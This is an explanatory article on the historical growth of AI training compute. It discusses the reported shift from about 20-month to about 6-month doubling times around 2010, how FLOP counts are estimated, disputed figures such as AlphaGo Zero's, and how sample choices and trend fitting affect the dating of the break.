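# The break in the growth of AI training compute around 2010 to 2012, and how much of later progress it explains

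## Training compute and the claim that its growth changed around 2010 to 2012

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine learning model. From the 1950s until about 2010, the training compute of well-known models doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with the growth of computer hardware performance. Then, as researchers turned to deep learning, it began doubling about every six months, and growth has stayed near that rate since. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) measured both rates in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, using estimates for 123 models going back to 1952.

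The break interests people who want to explain why AI has improved so much since 2012, or to guess how fast it will improve next. Accounts of AI progress usually name three inputs: better algorithms, more data and more compute. Algorithms and data are hard to track over time, but compute is much easier to quantify, as OpenAI pointed out in *AI and Compute* (2018), so it has become the usual starting point for measuring these inputs.

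### What training involves and how to count it

A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple transformation and passes on the result. The weights start at random values, so the output is useless at first.

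Training is the procedure that improves a network's weights. In the forward pass, a program feeds in an example, such as a photograph labeled "cat", and computes the network's output layer by layer. It then compares the output with the label and, in the backward pass, works back through the layers to find which way each weight should move to reduce the error. The program adjusts the weights slightly and goes on to the next examples, often making many complete runs through the data, called epochs.

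Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, and the number of operations follows from the size of the network and the amount of data. In the forward pass each connection between units costs one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes six operations per connection per example, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the resulting rule for modern language models:

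training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

An example here is one token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. A model with one billion parameters that goes once through 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁰. (Image networks often use the same weight at many places in a picture, and for them one has to count connections instead of parameters.)

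The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored as digits and an exponent. FLOP, a quantity of work, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, a speed, because their abbreviations are similar. OpenAI uses a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64e19 FLOP ("e19" means "times 10¹⁹").

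A training run takes the same number of FLOP on a slow machine as on a fast one, so counting operations is a better way to compare a simple network from 1959 with a current language model than counting dollars or hours. Sevilla and colleagues count only the final training run, because papers often omit the trial runs researchers make while choosing settings. Training compute is therefore less than the compute used in the whole research project, by an amount that outsiders usually cannot know.

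### Moore's law, logarithmic charts and doubling times

The slow period is usually compared with Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points for the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Each point gave the number of components per chip at which the cost per component was lowest. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put the growth at roughly a doubling every year and projected chips with 65,000 components by 1975. In 1975 he lowered his forecast to about a doubling every two years by the end of the decade (Moore, 1975). Engineers had gained a good deal from cleverer circuit layouts, and he thought this source of gains was close to running out.

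Strictly, Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip, but people who write about AI tend to use it more loosely, to mean that computing performance doubles about every two years. The loose version is a useful baseline. If researchers spend the same amount on each training run every year, their compute can rise only as fast as hardware improves per dollar, so we would expect it to grow at about Moore's pace. Growth well above that pace needs another explanation.

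Training compute has grown too much to show clearly on a chart with an ordinary vertical axis. Epoch AI estimates that the image-recognition network AlexNet took 4.7e17 FLOP in 2012 and that xAI's language model Grok 4 took 5e26 in 2025. If the column for Grok 4 were a kilometre high, the one for AlexNet would be about a thousandth of a millimetre. A logarithmic axis solves this problem by giving every multiplication by ten the same distance. Moore's 1965 chart also had a logarithmic vertical axis, which EEJournal describes as base-2, so each step up meant one more doubling. On a logarithmic axis, a constant growth rate appears as a straight line, and faster growth makes the line steeper. A one-time jump appears as a vertical step, while a lasting change in the growth rate appears as a bend. The line for training compute is claimed to bend in this way around 2010.

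There are two common ways to state how steep the line is: the doubling time in months, and the multiple by which compute grows each year. With a doubling time of T months, a year holds 12/T doublings, and yearly growth is

growth per year = 2^(12/T)

A yearly growth multiple g corresponds to a doubling time of T = 12 × log 2 / log g months. If compute grows fivefold each year, it doubles every 5.2 months. Some studies give the slope in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, which is 3.61 divided by T.

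| Doubling time | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 0.15 | 32 times |
| 20 months | 1.5 times | 0.18 | 64 times |
| 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 0.63 | about 2 million times |
| 3.4 months | 11.5 times | 1.06 | about 42 billion times |

The last column matters for any extrapolation, because small differences in doubling time compound. Over a decade, compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows nearly 20,000 times as much as compute that doubles every 5.7 months.

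### The turn to deep learning

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. The deep learning transition is the period, roughly 2009 to 2012, when researchers took up such networks and began to train them on graphics chips. These chips, known as GPUs, do many multiplications and additions at once, as neural networks require. The best-known event of the transition was in September 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with AlexNet, an eight-layer network. They trained it in five to six days on two graphics cards. Each card could do about 1.6 trillion operations a second, compared with about 0.2 trillion for an ordinary processor of the time. The same training on a processor would have taken well over a month, according to *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a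 chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning. The transition is usually dated to a range of years because AlexNet had forerunners. Sevilla and colleagues point to work on GPUs for machine learning from 2005, networks about as deep as AlexNet from 2010, and speech recognition, where deep learning became the dominant approach between 2009 and early 2012.

### The published growth rates

OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest well-known training runs had risen 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind published in October 2017. That is about 18 doublings, which would take just over five years at the 3.4-month doubling time OpenAI gave, consistent with the gap between the two systems. A 2019 addendum extended the series back to 1959 and divided it into two eras, before and after 2012. AI research went through booms and funding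 droughts over those decades, but OpenAI found that they had little effect on the compute trend.

The 2022 study by Sevilla and co-authors came next. Epoch AI's database, which now covers more than 3,500 models, began with the data from that study. Two terms from the database recur in the literature. A notable model is one that improved on the state of the art, received more than 1,000 citations, has historical importance or was widely used. A frontier model is one that ranked among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. Epoch AI published growth rates for both groups in 2024, and it continues to update a fitted trend for notable models.

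| Source | Date | Models | Before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2018 | 15 large training runs since 2012 | not covered | 3.4 months (11.5 times a year) |
| OpenAI, addendum | 2019 | 10 older results added, from 1959 on | about 2 years (1.4 times a year) | 3.4 months (11.5 times a year) |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2022 | 123 milestone models, 1952 to 2022 | about 20 months (1.5 times a year) | 5.7 months (4.3 times a year) |
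| Epoch AI | 2024 | notable and frontier models, 2010 to May 2024 | not covered | notable: 4.1 times a year (5.9 months); frontier: 5.3 times a year (5.0 months) |
| Epoch AI, current fit | models to September 2025 | 428 notable models since 2010 | not covered | 4.4 times a year in the headline (5.6 months), 4.7 in the regression results (5.4 months) |

Only OpenAI's addendum and the 2022 study cover the periods both before and after the break. The other rows cover only the fast period, so they provide no evidence on whether growth changed.

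The fast growth has lasted. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the 2022 study, reports that training compute had grown by a factor of ten billion since 2010. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced a factor of 64 over those twelve years.

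### Three questions that are easy to run together

Compute began to grow faster at about the time AI began to improve faster. Anyone who concludes from this that compute explains the improvement is mixing up three questions.

Dates and FLOP counts are enough to establish whether the growth of training compute changed, and when. But they don't measure how well the models performed, so we can't tell from them how much the additional compute achieved.

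Another question is what share of AI progress comes from compute. Researchers also find better algorithms, which reach the same performance with fewer operations. These gains are large. The June 2024 edition of Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* equated algorithmic progress in language models with a doubling of compute every 5 to 14 months. Epoch AI also estimated that year that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade came from larger scale. A share like this covers all the progress of the period, including whatever would have happened at the old growth rate, so we cannot infer from it what made progress speed up.

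The surge is the part of progress after the break that exceeds what the earlier rate of progress would have delivered. The remaining question is how much of it is due to the change in compute growth. Compute was already growing by a factor of about 1.5 a year before the break, so only the growth beyond that rate counts towards the answer. The answer also depends on how fast algorithms were improving before the break.

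Compute's share of progress after 2012 does not determine how much of the acceleration in progress it explains. Suppose that compute supplied two-thirds of all progress after 2012. If algorithms improved at the same pace before and after, faster compute growth explains the entire acceleration. If algorithms also sped up in those years, it explains only part of the acceleration, even though compute's share of progress is still two-thirds. Compute could also explain the whole acceleration while accounting for less than half of total progress, if algorithms had been improving quickly and steadily since well before 2010.

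## Building the data: estimating each run and choosing which models count

To find out whether training compute began to grow faster, researchers need a list of models with a date and a FLOP count for each. The dates are easy to find, but most papers don't give a FLOP count, so researchers have to estimate it from other details. They also have to choose which of the thousands of published models to include. Both tasks involve judgement, and a few of those judgements can shift the trend line.

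### Counting operations and measuring chip time

One way to reconstruct a training run is to count the operations, as in the rule for language models above. In its general form the rule is

training compute ≈ 3 × operations per forward pass × examples × epochs

The factor of 3 includes the backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because it involves two calculations for each layer, each about as large as the layer's forward calculation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that one finds how the error depends on the layer's weights and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs. A common mistake is to confuse FLOP with multiply-adds. Some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, and readers who miss this get an estimate half the correct size.

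The other way is to start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that the chips reach in practice. It is always well below one because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. OpenAI assumed 33% for graphics chips and 17% for ordinary processors, while Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs spread over many chips. Peak speed can also be uncertain, because many chips work several times faster on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reports a week of training on one chip but not the number format, and Epoch AI reckons that this omission alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

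AlexNet is a good model to practise on because its authors described both the network and the hardware. A forward pass takes about 0.75 billion multiply-adds, and the network went 90 times through 1.2 million images. Counting operations gives

0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI arrived at 4.7e17, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days; the small gap probably comes from rounding in the inputs. For the chip-time estimate, we need the two graphics cards, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second, and the training time of five to six days, say 5.5 days or 475,200 seconds:

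2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,200 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, about 7% more than the other estimate of 4.7e17 FLOP. If the lower estimate is right, the cards ran at 31% of their peak, close to the assumed 33%.

OpenAI worked out several other systems both ways, as a check:

| System | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time (petaflop/s-days) | Larger divided by smaller |
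|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.07 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.09 |
| VGG (image recognition) | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| DeepSpeech2 (speech recognition) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Neural Architecture Search (network design) | 22 | 31 | 1.4 |

In a similar comparison, Epoch AI found that the two methods' estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. It recommends counting operations where the paper gives enough detail, since the other method depends on hardware utilisation, which is hard to guess.

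### How wrong the estimates can be

OpenAI aimed to estimate the training compute of models since 2012 to within a factor of two to three. Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be within a factor of about two. To allow for this error, they multiplied every estimate by a random number between one half and two each time they refitted the trend. Epoch AI now labels its entries by confidence. The 90% range is a factor of 3 either way for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" entries and 31 for "speculative" entries.

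A threefold error in a run's estimated compute is about 1.6 doublings. On a trend that doubles every 5.7 months, that equals nine months of growth, which is small in a series that runs for more than a decade.

The estimates for models before 2012 are rougher. Computers differed more from one another, and many old papers left out hardware details, so OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, or five and a half years of growth at 20 months per doubling. The slope of the slow trend can still be roughly right, because the errors partly cancel across many models and the trend covers half a century, but the position of any single old model is unreliable.

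Some later entries also rest on rougher guesses than the stated error suggests. One is GNMT, the translation system Google published in September 2016. OpenAI knew that a training run on 96 graphics chips had taken nine days, which comes to about 2.1e20 FLOP. Google's production model used 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied the smaller run by the geometric mean of 10 and 100, about 32, to get 6.6e21 FLOP. Epoch AI's current table uses that figure, which makes GNMT's training run the largest in the table until 2018.

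Some upper bounds also seem to have turned into estimates. OpenAI's appendix lists a few influential results that needed little compute, and for some of them it gives only an upper bound. Generative adversarial networks, a method of generating images, took less than 0.006 petaflop/s-days, and the word-representation method Word2Vec took less than 0.00045. In FLOP, these bounds are 5.2e17 and 3.9e16. Epoch AI lists the same figures for the two models, though the true values could be much lower.

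### What counts as training: the case of AlphaGo Zero

Estimates based on the same numbers can differ by a factor of hundreds, depending on what counts as training. In Neural Architecture Search, a Google project from 2016, a program designed image networks by trial and error. It trained 12,800 networks, and by OpenAI's figures each took about 1.5e17 FLOP, less than AlexNet. For an ordinary model, estimators leave out the networks that researchers train and discard along the way. But here the search was itself the published method, so OpenAI counted all 12,800 networks, for a total of about 1.9e21 FLOP.

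AlphaGo Zero is a harder and more important case. OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise over AlexNet implies that AlphaGo Zero took about 1.4e23 to 1.5e23 FLOP. But Epoch AI's table, as of December 2026, lists 6.5e20 FLOP, only about 1,400 times AlexNet. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 200, far more than the error either organisation allows for.

The gap comes from how the program learned. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe two processes that ran in parallel. In self-play, the program played games against itself. Before each move, it ran a search of many simulations, and the network evaluated one board position in each simulation. In training, the program drew positions from recent games and adjusted the weights so that the network would better predict the moves the search had chosen and the eventual winner.

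The final version trained for about 40 days, playing 29 million games and updating its weights on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions each, or 6.3 billion positions. Dividing Epoch AI's figure of 6.5e20 FLOP by the number of positions gives about 1.0e11 FLOP per position. We can then check whether one update on one position should take that much compute.

The network has 40 blocks, each with two convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the board, so it uses the same weights at each of the 361 points. In AlphaGo Zero every such layer takes in 256 numbers per point and applies 256 filters, each 3 points wide and 3 high. With the formula for convolutional layers from Epoch AI's guide, one layer costs

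2 × 3² × 256 × 256 × 361 ≈ 4.3 × 10⁸ FLOP

A forward pass through all 80 layers takes 3.4e10 FLOP per position, and a full update takes three times as much, 1.0e11 FLOP. Over 6.3 billion positions, this makes 6.5e20 FLOP. This estimate excludes self-play and matches Epoch AI's figure to two digits.

Self-play costs far more. Silver and colleagues give 1,600 simulations per move for a shorter training run of three days. Suppose that the long run used the same number and that a game lasted 200 moves. Then self-play needed

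29 × 10⁶ × 200 × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about twice the value that OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise implies, well within the error expected from such assumptions. Self-play accounts for most of the compute because the program ran 1,600 forward passes to produce one position, while learning from that position took the equivalent of three.

So the lower figure almost certainly includes only the weight updates, and the higher one also includes the games. Epoch AI's entry for AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor program, also seems to leave out the games. It lists 5,064 processors and 1.1e20 FLOP, or about 2.2e16 FLOP per processor. One of AlexNet's graphics cards, running at full speed, could have done that much in under four hours, and AlphaZero's chips were far newer.

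It is less clear when and why Epoch AI changed its figure. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), an Epoch AI report, still put AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master above 1e23 FLOP and called them the first two models to pass that mark. The report dates from April 2024, so the revision must have come later. Epoch AI's *Changelog* has three entries, from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, but none explains the revision, and the guide to Epoch AI's estimation methods doesn't mention self-play.

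The higher figure, which includes the computing used to produce AlphaGo Zero's games, is the better measure of how much computing went into the leading systems. DeepMind had to run chips to make those games, and without them the program would have had nothing to learn from. One can argue that the lower figure is more consistent, since nobody counts the effort that went into taking and labelling AlexNet's photographs.

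The worst outcome would be a series that mixes the two, and Epoch AI's table may do so. Its figure for AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that learned the video game StarCraft II partly by playing against versions of itself, is 1.1e23, about 170 times its figure for AlphaGo Zero.

The choice of estimate also determines whether AlphaGo Zero is an outlier. At 1.5e23 FLOP, it used more than 20 times as much compute as any earlier model in Epoch AI's table. At 6.5e20 FLOP, it ranks fifth among models published by then, behind GNMT, Neural Architecture Search, the earlier AlphaGo Lee and a Google vision model. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time depends heavily on the higher figure.

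### Which models get into the sample

OpenAI chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and gave enough information to estimate it. Its chart therefore shows the high end of compute use in each period. It leaves out, for example, the variational autoencoder of December 2013, a very influential method of generating images that used about a thousandth of AlexNet's compute.

Sevilla and colleagues included a wider range of models. Each model had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to pass at least one test of notability, similar to those Epoch AI uses for its database today. For models from 2020 onwards, the researchers relied on their own judgement because new papers had not had time to collect citations.

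In its current database, Epoch AI also counts a model as notable if it cost more than a million dollars to develop. This comes close to choosing models because they used a lot of compute, when the aim is to measure how compute has grown. Few older machine learning models could have qualified this way, so the criterion probably raises the recent end of the trend and makes it look somewhat steeper.

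One training run can also appear several times in the current data. When a developer builds a new model on top of an existing one, Epoch AI includes the original's compute in the new model's total. Google made U-PaLM, Flan-PaLM and Minerva by training PaLM further. The table lists Minerva at 2.7e24 FLOP and the other three models at 2.5e24. A regression treats these as four independent observations, though nearly all the compute behind them comes from a single run. This makes the fit look more certain than it is, though it does not bias the slope in any obvious direction.

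Sevilla and colleagues removed models with unusually little training compute from their dataset. They compared each model with others published within a year and a half of it, on a logarithmic scale, and dropped those more than two standard deviations below the average. They report excluding 5 of 123 models in the text, but 7 in a chart label. Many of the excluded models came from new areas of research, such as poker, the card game Hanabi and simulated hide and seek. The researchers did not exclude models for using unusually large amounts of compute, because those models interested them most.

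They did, however, split the models from late 2015 onwards into two groups, "regular-scale" and "large-scale", and fitted a trend to each. A model counted as large-scale if it lay at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average of its time. In both cases the researchers had first picked out the models by eye and then chosen a cutoff that reproduced their choice. They tested how much the cutoff mattered:

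| Cutoff (standard deviations) | Large-scale models | Doubling time, large-scale | Doubling time, regular-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months | 6.7 months |

The slopes hardly depend on the exact cutoff. But the table can't show whether there were two groups, because one could draw such a line through any broad cloud of points. Sevilla and colleagues write that they are not confident in the distinction. The split is not important for the break around 2010 because it concerns only later models.

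#### Record-setters and the running top ten

Many people care mainly about the largest models, since these are the most likely to advance the field. The simplest way to track them is to keep only the models that used more compute than any model before them. Sevilla and colleagues found 26 of these record-setting models between 1952 and 2022, but they advise against fitting trends to them because a few unusually expensive projects can dominate the result.

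The compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero affects which later models count as records. If training it took 1.5e23 FLOP in October 2017, no other model in Epoch AI's table sets a record until GPT-3 in May 2020, and the record line is flat for two and a half years. If it took 6.5e20, AlphaGo Zero never held the record, and several models set new ones before GPT-3, including a Facebook vision model in 2018 and Google's language model T5 in 2019.

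Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest when it was released. This definition is more robust because a single outlier can take up only one of the ten places, so models somewhat below the record still count.

#### The thin record before 2010

Only 19 of the 123 models in the 2022 study date from before 2010, or one for every three years. The estimate of slower growth before the claimed break depends on these 19 models.

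The choice of which models to include matters because models from the same period used very different amounts of compute. In Epoch AI's current list, the models from 2008 and 2009 range from 1.6e9 FLOP, for an early neural network that worked on graphs, to 4.2e15 FLOP, for one that recognised handwritten digits. With a spread of more than a millionfold, adding or omitting a few models could change the slope of the trend line.

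Sevilla and colleagues considered how a larger sample would change the trend. The added models would mostly come from less-cited papers with smaller budgets. Adding them evenly across all years would lower the trend line without changing its slope. In practice, though, obscure papers from recent decades are easier to find than those from the 1960s. The additions would therefore lower the end of the pre-2010 trend line more than its start, making the estimated doubling time for that period slightly longer.

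They expected the opposite for the years after 2010. Training compute seemed to be growing more slowly for the largest models than for the rest, so adding more small models would shorten the average doubling time. If both guesses are right, a larger sample would make the break sharper.

The second guess is hard to check because the larger sample also covers more years. The estimated doubling time was 5.6 months for the 98 models in the 2022 study and about 5.4 months, with a 90% range of 5.0 to 5.7, in Epoch AI's fit to 428 models since 2010. The estimate fell, as expected, but by less than its margin of error.

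The early sample has also grown, and Epoch AI now lists about 60 models from before 2010 with a compute figure. About as many lack one, including the deep belief networks that Geoffrey Hinton's group published in 2006, the chess computer Deep Blue and the winners of the Netflix prize for film recommendations. To enter the trend, a model must be notable and have a paper with enough detail to calculate its compute, and such models may not be typical of their time.

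### The language models of 2007

Two of the newer entries, KN-LM and SB-LM, fit badly with the usual account. Google built both for machine translation and published them in June 2007, five years before AlexNet. Epoch AI lists KN-LM at 7.7e17 FLOP and SB-LM at 1.4e18. Both figures are higher than AlexNet's 4.7e17, and SB-LM's is three times as high. The next largest model before 2010 is a neural language model from 2000 with 6.3e15, less than a hundredth of KN-LM's figure.

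Both Google models are n-gram models, not neural networks. They predict the next word from counts of how often each short sequence of words occurs in a huge amount of text. To estimate how likely "tea" is after "a cup of", the program divides the count for "a cup of tea" by the count for "a cup of". The initials in the models' names refer to two ways of handling sequences that never occurred in the text. SB stands for "stupid backoff", which falls back on a shorter sequence, such as "cup of tea", and applies a fixed penalty. KN stands for Kneser–Ney smoothing, a more elaborate scheme that takes a little probability from the sequences that did occur and distributes it among those that didn't.

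Whether this can fairly be compared with training a network depends largely on how the FLOP figure was estimated. Epoch AI's list does not give the method, but the numbers look like estimates based on chip time. The list gives 400 processors for KN-LM and 1,500 for SB-LM, which works out to 1.9e15 operations per processor for KN-LM and half that for SB-LM. Those figures match a two-day run for KN-LM and a one-day run for SB-LM, both at an assumed speed of about 11 billion operations a second per processor.

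Counting the operations would give a much lower estimate. Suppose the text has a trillion words, and the program counts every sequence of one to five words. For each word it increments five counters, for a total of five trillion additions, or 5e12. Even if finding the right counter took a hundred further operations each time, the total would be about 5e14, thousands of times less than 1.4e18. The two methods agree within a factor of two for neural networks because nearly all the work is arithmetic, but the processors in a job like this one probably spend most of their time sorting, looking things up and moving data.

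The counters also hold whole numbers, so the operations on them are integer operations rather than floating-point ones. That alone does not disqualify the models, since Epoch AI records integer operations for older systems where those were the relevant ones.

Whether to include the two models therefore depends on the question. Their figures are probably much too high as estimates of the arithmetic done in training, but they are a reasonable measure of how much computing a company was willing to devote to one model, since Google used 1,500 processors for a language model in 2007.

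If we include them, fast growth in the largest runs begins around 2013, after a plateau that covers the whole deep learning transition. The next model to exceed SB-LM was DistBelief NNLM, a neural language model that Google published in January 2013, with 2.6e18 FLOP. The record had risen by a factor of less than two in five and a half years. Even at the slow rate, a doubling every 20 months, it would have risen tenfold. It then climbed quickly, to 5.6e19 FLOP by September 2014.

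Without the two models, the neural language model of 2000 holds the record for almost ten years, until one from Johns Hopkins University passes it in September 2010 with 5.4e16. With or without them, records are a poor guide to the date of the break, because there were so few large runs in those years.

Two entries among about 60 would have little effect on a trend fitted through all the notable models, though they would raise its end slightly and so shorten the early doubling time. They don't affect Epoch AI's current published fit, which starts in 2010. The evidence therefore still supports a break in the compute of typical models. The claim that the largest training runs also began to grow faster around 2010 is considerably weaker, and it holds only for neural networks.

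We know about the two models because Google published a paper. There may also have been other large industrial models before 2010 that nobody described. Sevilla and colleagues note that their data lean towards academic publications, since companies disclose less about commercial systems.

### Missing figures since 2023

In recent years, secrecy has made the training compute of the largest models harder to estimate. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues listed 81 models confirmed to be above 1e23 FLOP. They found another 86 that might have passed that threshold, including Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora, but the developers had not released enough detail to confirm it. Epoch AI's list has no compute figure for OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In December 2026, the newest model in its table of notable models with known compute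 was from September 2025.

Some of the available estimates are weak. Epoch AI lists 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023, based on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. It cites this figure as an example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, that label implies a 90% range from about 7e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. The upper end is higher than the estimate for Grok 4, which came out more than two years later.

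When Epoch AI has almost no information about a model's hardware, it sometimes estimates the training compute from the model's performance. It fits a curve to the standard test scores of models with known compute, then uses the curve to work out how much compute the model probably needed to reach its score. This can give a sensible rough figure, but it assumes a relation between compute and performance, so Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study that relation. Anyone measuring how much of AI progress compute explains has to exclude them, because otherwise the argument would be circular.

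Several of the companies with the largest budgets have stopped disclosing training details, so the gaps in the data are not random either. Developers who release their models openly, many of them Chinese, tend to publish the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which are enough to calculate the compute. In Epoch AI's table, every model from July to September 2025 lies between 5e23 and 1.5e25 FLOP except Grok 4, at 5e26. If the undisclosed models are mostly large, a trend fitted to the others understates recent growth, and an apparent slowdown could simply be the result of the biggest developers disclosing less.

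Short-run figures from such data are close to useless. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on competition between states over AI, compares the median training compute of notable models from year to year. The median rises 48-fold from 2023 to 2024, from 6.3e22 to 3.0e24 FLOP, but only 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025. The paper attributes the jump to the rapid development of large language models and uses 1.35 as its estimate of current growth. Compute growth is unlikely to have collapsed like this within a year. A change in the mix of models sampled is a likelier explanation, since the 2023 entries include many small models for biology, sound and images, and the 2025 entries include far fewer.

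## Fitting the trend and dating the break

Researchers get a doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of training compute. With t as a model's publication date in years, the line is

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × t

and a program picks the values of a and b that make the squared vertical distances between the line and the models add up to as little as possible. The slope b is in orders of magnitude per year, so the doubling time is 3.61/b months. To look for a break, one chooses a dividing year and fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. Sevilla and colleagues divided their data at 2010 and got slopes of about 0.17 and 0.64, which correspond to doubling times of 21.3 and 5.6 months.

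Two lines fitted this way don't have to meet at the dividing year. A kinked exponential adds the condition that they do:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b₁ × t + (b₂ − b₁) × max(0, t − τ)

The last term is zero until the break date τ, so the slope is b₁ before τ and b₂ after it. Compute does not jump at τ. A program can also use this equation to search for the best-fitting τ instead of starting from a chosen one, but neither of the two studies that cover the years on both sides of the break ran such a search.

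### How precise the slopes are

Sevilla and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate how much their slopes depend on which models are in the sample. In each of 1,000 rounds, a program draws a sample of the original size at random from the list, with replacement, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. It then adds the random error of up to a factor of two to the compute estimates, refits the line and records the slope. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the recorded slopes.

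The added error has little effect, because models from the same period differ from each other by much more than a factor of two. In a 2024 analysis of 333 notable models, Epoch AI got a mean squared error of about 3.3 around the trend line. That makes the typical distance 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 65. The slope can still be precise, because its standard error is roughly

s / (σ × √n)

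where s is the typical distance of a model from the line, σ is the standard deviation of the publication dates and n is the number of models. A long period helps as much as a large sample. The 19 models from before 2010 are spread over 58 years, and they put the early slope between 0.12 and 0.22. The 98 later models cover only 12 years, and they leave a slightly wider range, from 0.58 to 0.72.

These two ranges are far apart, so the change in slope is unlikely to be due to chance in which models were included. The contrast also appears among record-setting models alone, whose compute doubled every 19.9 months before 2010 and every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016. From 2009 to 2022, compute doubled every 6.0 months for vision models (5.1 to 7.4) and every 4.8 months for language models (4.1 to 6.2). Game-playing systems show no clear trend, and their interval includes zero growth.

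The bootstrap can't correct for an unrepresentative list, and it leaves out uncertainty about the dividing year because it keeps that year fixed in every round.

### 2010 or 2012

To see whether the dividing year matters, Sevilla and colleagues fitted each period with two different boundaries:

| Period | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2009 | 19 | 21.3 months | 16.2 to 31.3 | 0.77 |
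| 1952 to 2011 | 26 | 19.6 months | 15.6 to 25.0 | 0.83 |
| 2010 to 2022 | 98 | 5.6 months | 5.0 to 6.2 | 0.70 |
| 2012 to 2022 | 91 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.7 | 0.58 |

(R² is the share of the variation in log compute that the publication date accounts for. It is lower for the period from 2012 partly because a shorter period contains less growth.)

Moving the boundary by two years reassigns only seven models, and both doubling times stay well inside their intervals. Either year therefore works for estimating the two growth rates, but for the same reason the comparison can't show which year is right.

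The 2022 paper lists the compute on each fitted line at the beginning and end of its period, which is enough to estimate where the lines cross. With the data divided at 2010, the early line ends at 2e14 FLOP and the later line starts at 1e15, five times higher. The gap shrinks by about 0.47 orders of magnitude for each year back in time, so the lines cross in 2008 or early 2009. With the data divided at 2012, the early line ends at 3e15 FLOP and the later line starts near 1e17. These lines cross between mid-2008 and the end of 2009, depending on when in 2012 the later line is taken to start. If growth changed pace without a jump, the 2022 data therefore suggest that it did so around 2009, slightly earlier than either dividing year.

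Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 by judgement, after noting that they saw no obvious discontinuity to mark the start of the new era. Their case is historical and rests on AlexNet's forerunners:

- **Size and depth.** Models at least as large as AlexNet had existed since the early 2000s. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues trained networks with up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight.
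- **Graphics chips.** Researchers trained convolutional networks on them by 2006 and support-vector machines, an older kind of classifier, by 2008. In 2009 a group at Stanford used them for a network with 100 million parameters.
- **Performance.** Cireşan's networks clearly beat earlier results on handwritten digits, and a neural language model from 2010 beat all its competitors on a test using text from the Wall Street Journal.
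- **Speech recognition.** Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton held a workshop on deep learning for speech in 2009. By 2012 four leading speech laboratories had published a joint paper in its favour.

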